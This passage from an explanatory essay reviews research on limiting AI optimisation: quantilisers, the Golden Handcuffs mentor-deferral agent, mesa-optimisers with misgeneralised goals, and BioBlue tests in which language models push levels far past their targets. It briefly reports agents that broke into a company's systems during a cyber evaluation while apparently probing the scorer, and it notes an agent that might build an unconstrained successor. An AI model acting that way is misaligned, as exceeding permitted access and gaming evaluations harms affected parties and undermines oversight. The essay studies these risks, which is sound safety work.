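Jessica Taylor proposed a more precise limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as those a trusted person might take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their probability under γ. With q = 0.01, it chooses among the best 1% of ordinary behaviour.

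Restricting the choice to a share q of the probability multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so the quantiliser's policy π satisfies

π(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

expected harm under π ≤ (expected harm under γ) / q

The designer never has to define or measure c. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes a catastrophic action at most 1% of the time, even if every catastrophic action ranks at the top. In that case, a maximiser would always take one. The 1% limit holds however large the utilities are, because the quantiliser uses only their order.

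Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can choose an action only if that action appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n · γ(a). Its expected harm is therefore at most n times the base policy's.

A quantiliser cannot perform better than the best options in its base distribution. Lowering q strengthens the selection but weakens the guarantee. At q = 0.0001, the limit in the example is 100%, so there is no guarantee at all.

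Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Quantilising ten actions in turn at q = 0.1 loosens the bound by a factor of 10 each time, or ten billion over the whole sequence. Quantilising complete ten-step plans instead keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trustworthy distribution over whole plans.

A designer can use a quantiliser without knowing where a proxy fails, which Maier and colleagues think nobody can know in advance. The method does need a base distribution in which serious harm is so rare that multiplying its probability by 1/q still leaves an acceptable risk. This requirement is demanding, but designers can at least estimate that probability for familiar kinds of harm.

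### Making the agent afraid to lose

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes another way a bounded reward produces caution. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially believes that rewards as low as −L are possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose.

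The agent hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI policy, whenever the future value it predicts is −1 or lower. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that every reward from now on will be −L. Since no reward exceeds 1, its predicted value is at most

1 · (1 − p) + (−L) · p = 1 − (L + 1) · p

This reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to bring in the mentor.

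The agent also sometimes gives control to a randomly chosen mentor, so that it can learn strategies it would be too cautious to try alone. At step t, it starts a period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two main theorems. The first, on capability, shows that over time the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. Among the first T steps, the number with a noticeable shortfall grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any small positive ε.

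The guarantee may be uninformative for a very long time. The theorem bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls, and one term in that bound is 6(L + 1)² · T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed T anyway. With L = 999, this term stays above T until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps. A real agent might learn much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The second theorem concerns safety. It implies that the reward-maximising part of the agent is never the first to trigger an event E, provided that

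L ≥ 2^(K + C)

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a fixed constant. The agent never triggers E if no mentor ever does.

The proof works because the agent's beliefs cover every environment that a program can generate, with more weight on shorter programs. Some of those programs describe a world that behaves normally until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. If E has never happened, past experience can't rule out such a world. If E also has a short description, these worlds keep enough weight to lower the predicted value of any action that would trigger E. The agent then prefers another action or leaves the choice to a mentor.

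The required L doubles with every extra bit in the event's description. Ignoring the constant, an event with a 20-bit description requires an L of about a million, and one with a 100-bit description requires about 10³⁰. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and describing an event like "deceives its operators" would surely take far more.

No computer can calculate these beliefs exactly, because they average over infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this and say that experiments are still needed to show whether a practical version can balance safety and performance. They also note that the agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones, and that it might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

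Golden Handcuffs gives some reason to doubt that keeping internal numbers small makes a system safe. The agent's caution depends on value estimates that can fall very low. If a cap kept them above −10, the agent would need to estimate at least an 18% chance of permanent disaster before that threat alone brought in the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen note that a designer could instead keep all rewards between 0 and 1 and squeeze the true ones into the top 1/(L + 1) of that range. This requires high numerical precision. With L above about 34 million, 32-bit arithmetic would round every true reward to exactly 1, and the agent could no longer tell a good outcome from a mediocre one.

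### Search inside a network

The proposals above assume that the designer knows what the agent is maximising, but a trained network might pursue something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything.

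Training is an optimiser too, since it searches through settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that also runs a search a mesa-optimiser, and its internal goal the mesa-objective. Nobody writes the mesa-objective directly. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behaviour in training would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

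Bounding the training signal does not guarantee that the trained network's goals will be bounded. Hubinger and colleagues warn that safety properties of the training process may not carry over to the network it produces. Once training ends, a network's outputs depend on its weights and inputs, not on the reward. A network trained on a reward that never exceeded 1 could still seek as much of something as it can get.

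A bound on activations limits a network's internal values, but it probably wouldn't stop the network from running a search. Suppose a network starts with equal weights on 1,000 candidate plans, adding up to 1. In each round it multiplies the best plan's weight by e², or about 7.4, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The best plan has a weight of 0.007 after one round and 0.994 after six. Every weight stays between 0 and 1, and each round needs a logit gap of only 2. A stricter cap on that gap would make the search take more rounds, but it would still end at the same plan.

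Limiting the number of rounds is more promising. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it must produce an output. Language models partly escape this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, which they then read back as input. Capping the length of that reasoning restricts the search directly, but also prevents any useful work the extra steps would have done.

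It is hard to tell from behaviour whether today's models contain mesa-optimisers in this strict sense, because the definition concerns internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce mesa-optimisers as very poorly understood. Behaviour can still suggest aims that nobody specified. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents which broke into the company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

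### Language models with a target to hit

Giving a language model a bounded goal in words is much easier than building one into its training. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a level near a target. At each step the model chose how much to add to the level, and a random change then raised or lowered it. Adding a unit earned one point, but if the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The model saw each kind of reward separately, along with the full history of the run. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps.

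With one target, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent targets, they often managed well at first and then pushed one level far too high. These are four steps from the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, by GPT-4o mini:

| Step | Added to level B | Level B, relative to target | Level A, relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | +5 | −2 |
| 26 | 20 | +284 | −4 |
| 44 | 75 | +871 | +1 |
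| 99 | 325 | +10,984 | −6 |

By the end, the model lost more than 100,000 points at each step and gained at most 325 for the units it added. It still kept level A close to its target throughout, so the losses did not simply come from losing track of the task.

Another test used diminishing returns instead of targets. At each step, the model divided up to 10 units between two totals that started at 110 and 120. It earned a logarithmic reward for each total and lost points for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. Its logarithmic rewards came to about 254 points. An even split of the same units would have earned about 337 and avoided an imbalance penalty that reached 460 points in the last step alone. A hint in the instructions about the need for balance reduced these failures but did not eliminate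 them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble runaway optimisers, but they make no claim about the mechanism. One of their hypotheses, self-imitation, fits the extreme run better than maximisation does. The task set no upper limit on additions, so a model maximising consumption could have added a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead mostly added five more units than it had the time before, as if continuing a number sequence. The runaway may therefore have come from the pattern in the text rather than from a goal.

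The evidence has other weaknesses. Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by manually reading and annotating logs, and they give no overall failure rates. The point for each added unit also gave the models a small reason to add more, which a pure target task would not. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the models didn't need the history to do well, so the task could be run again showing only the current levels and the latest rewards. If the levels still ran away, self-imitation could not be the main cause.
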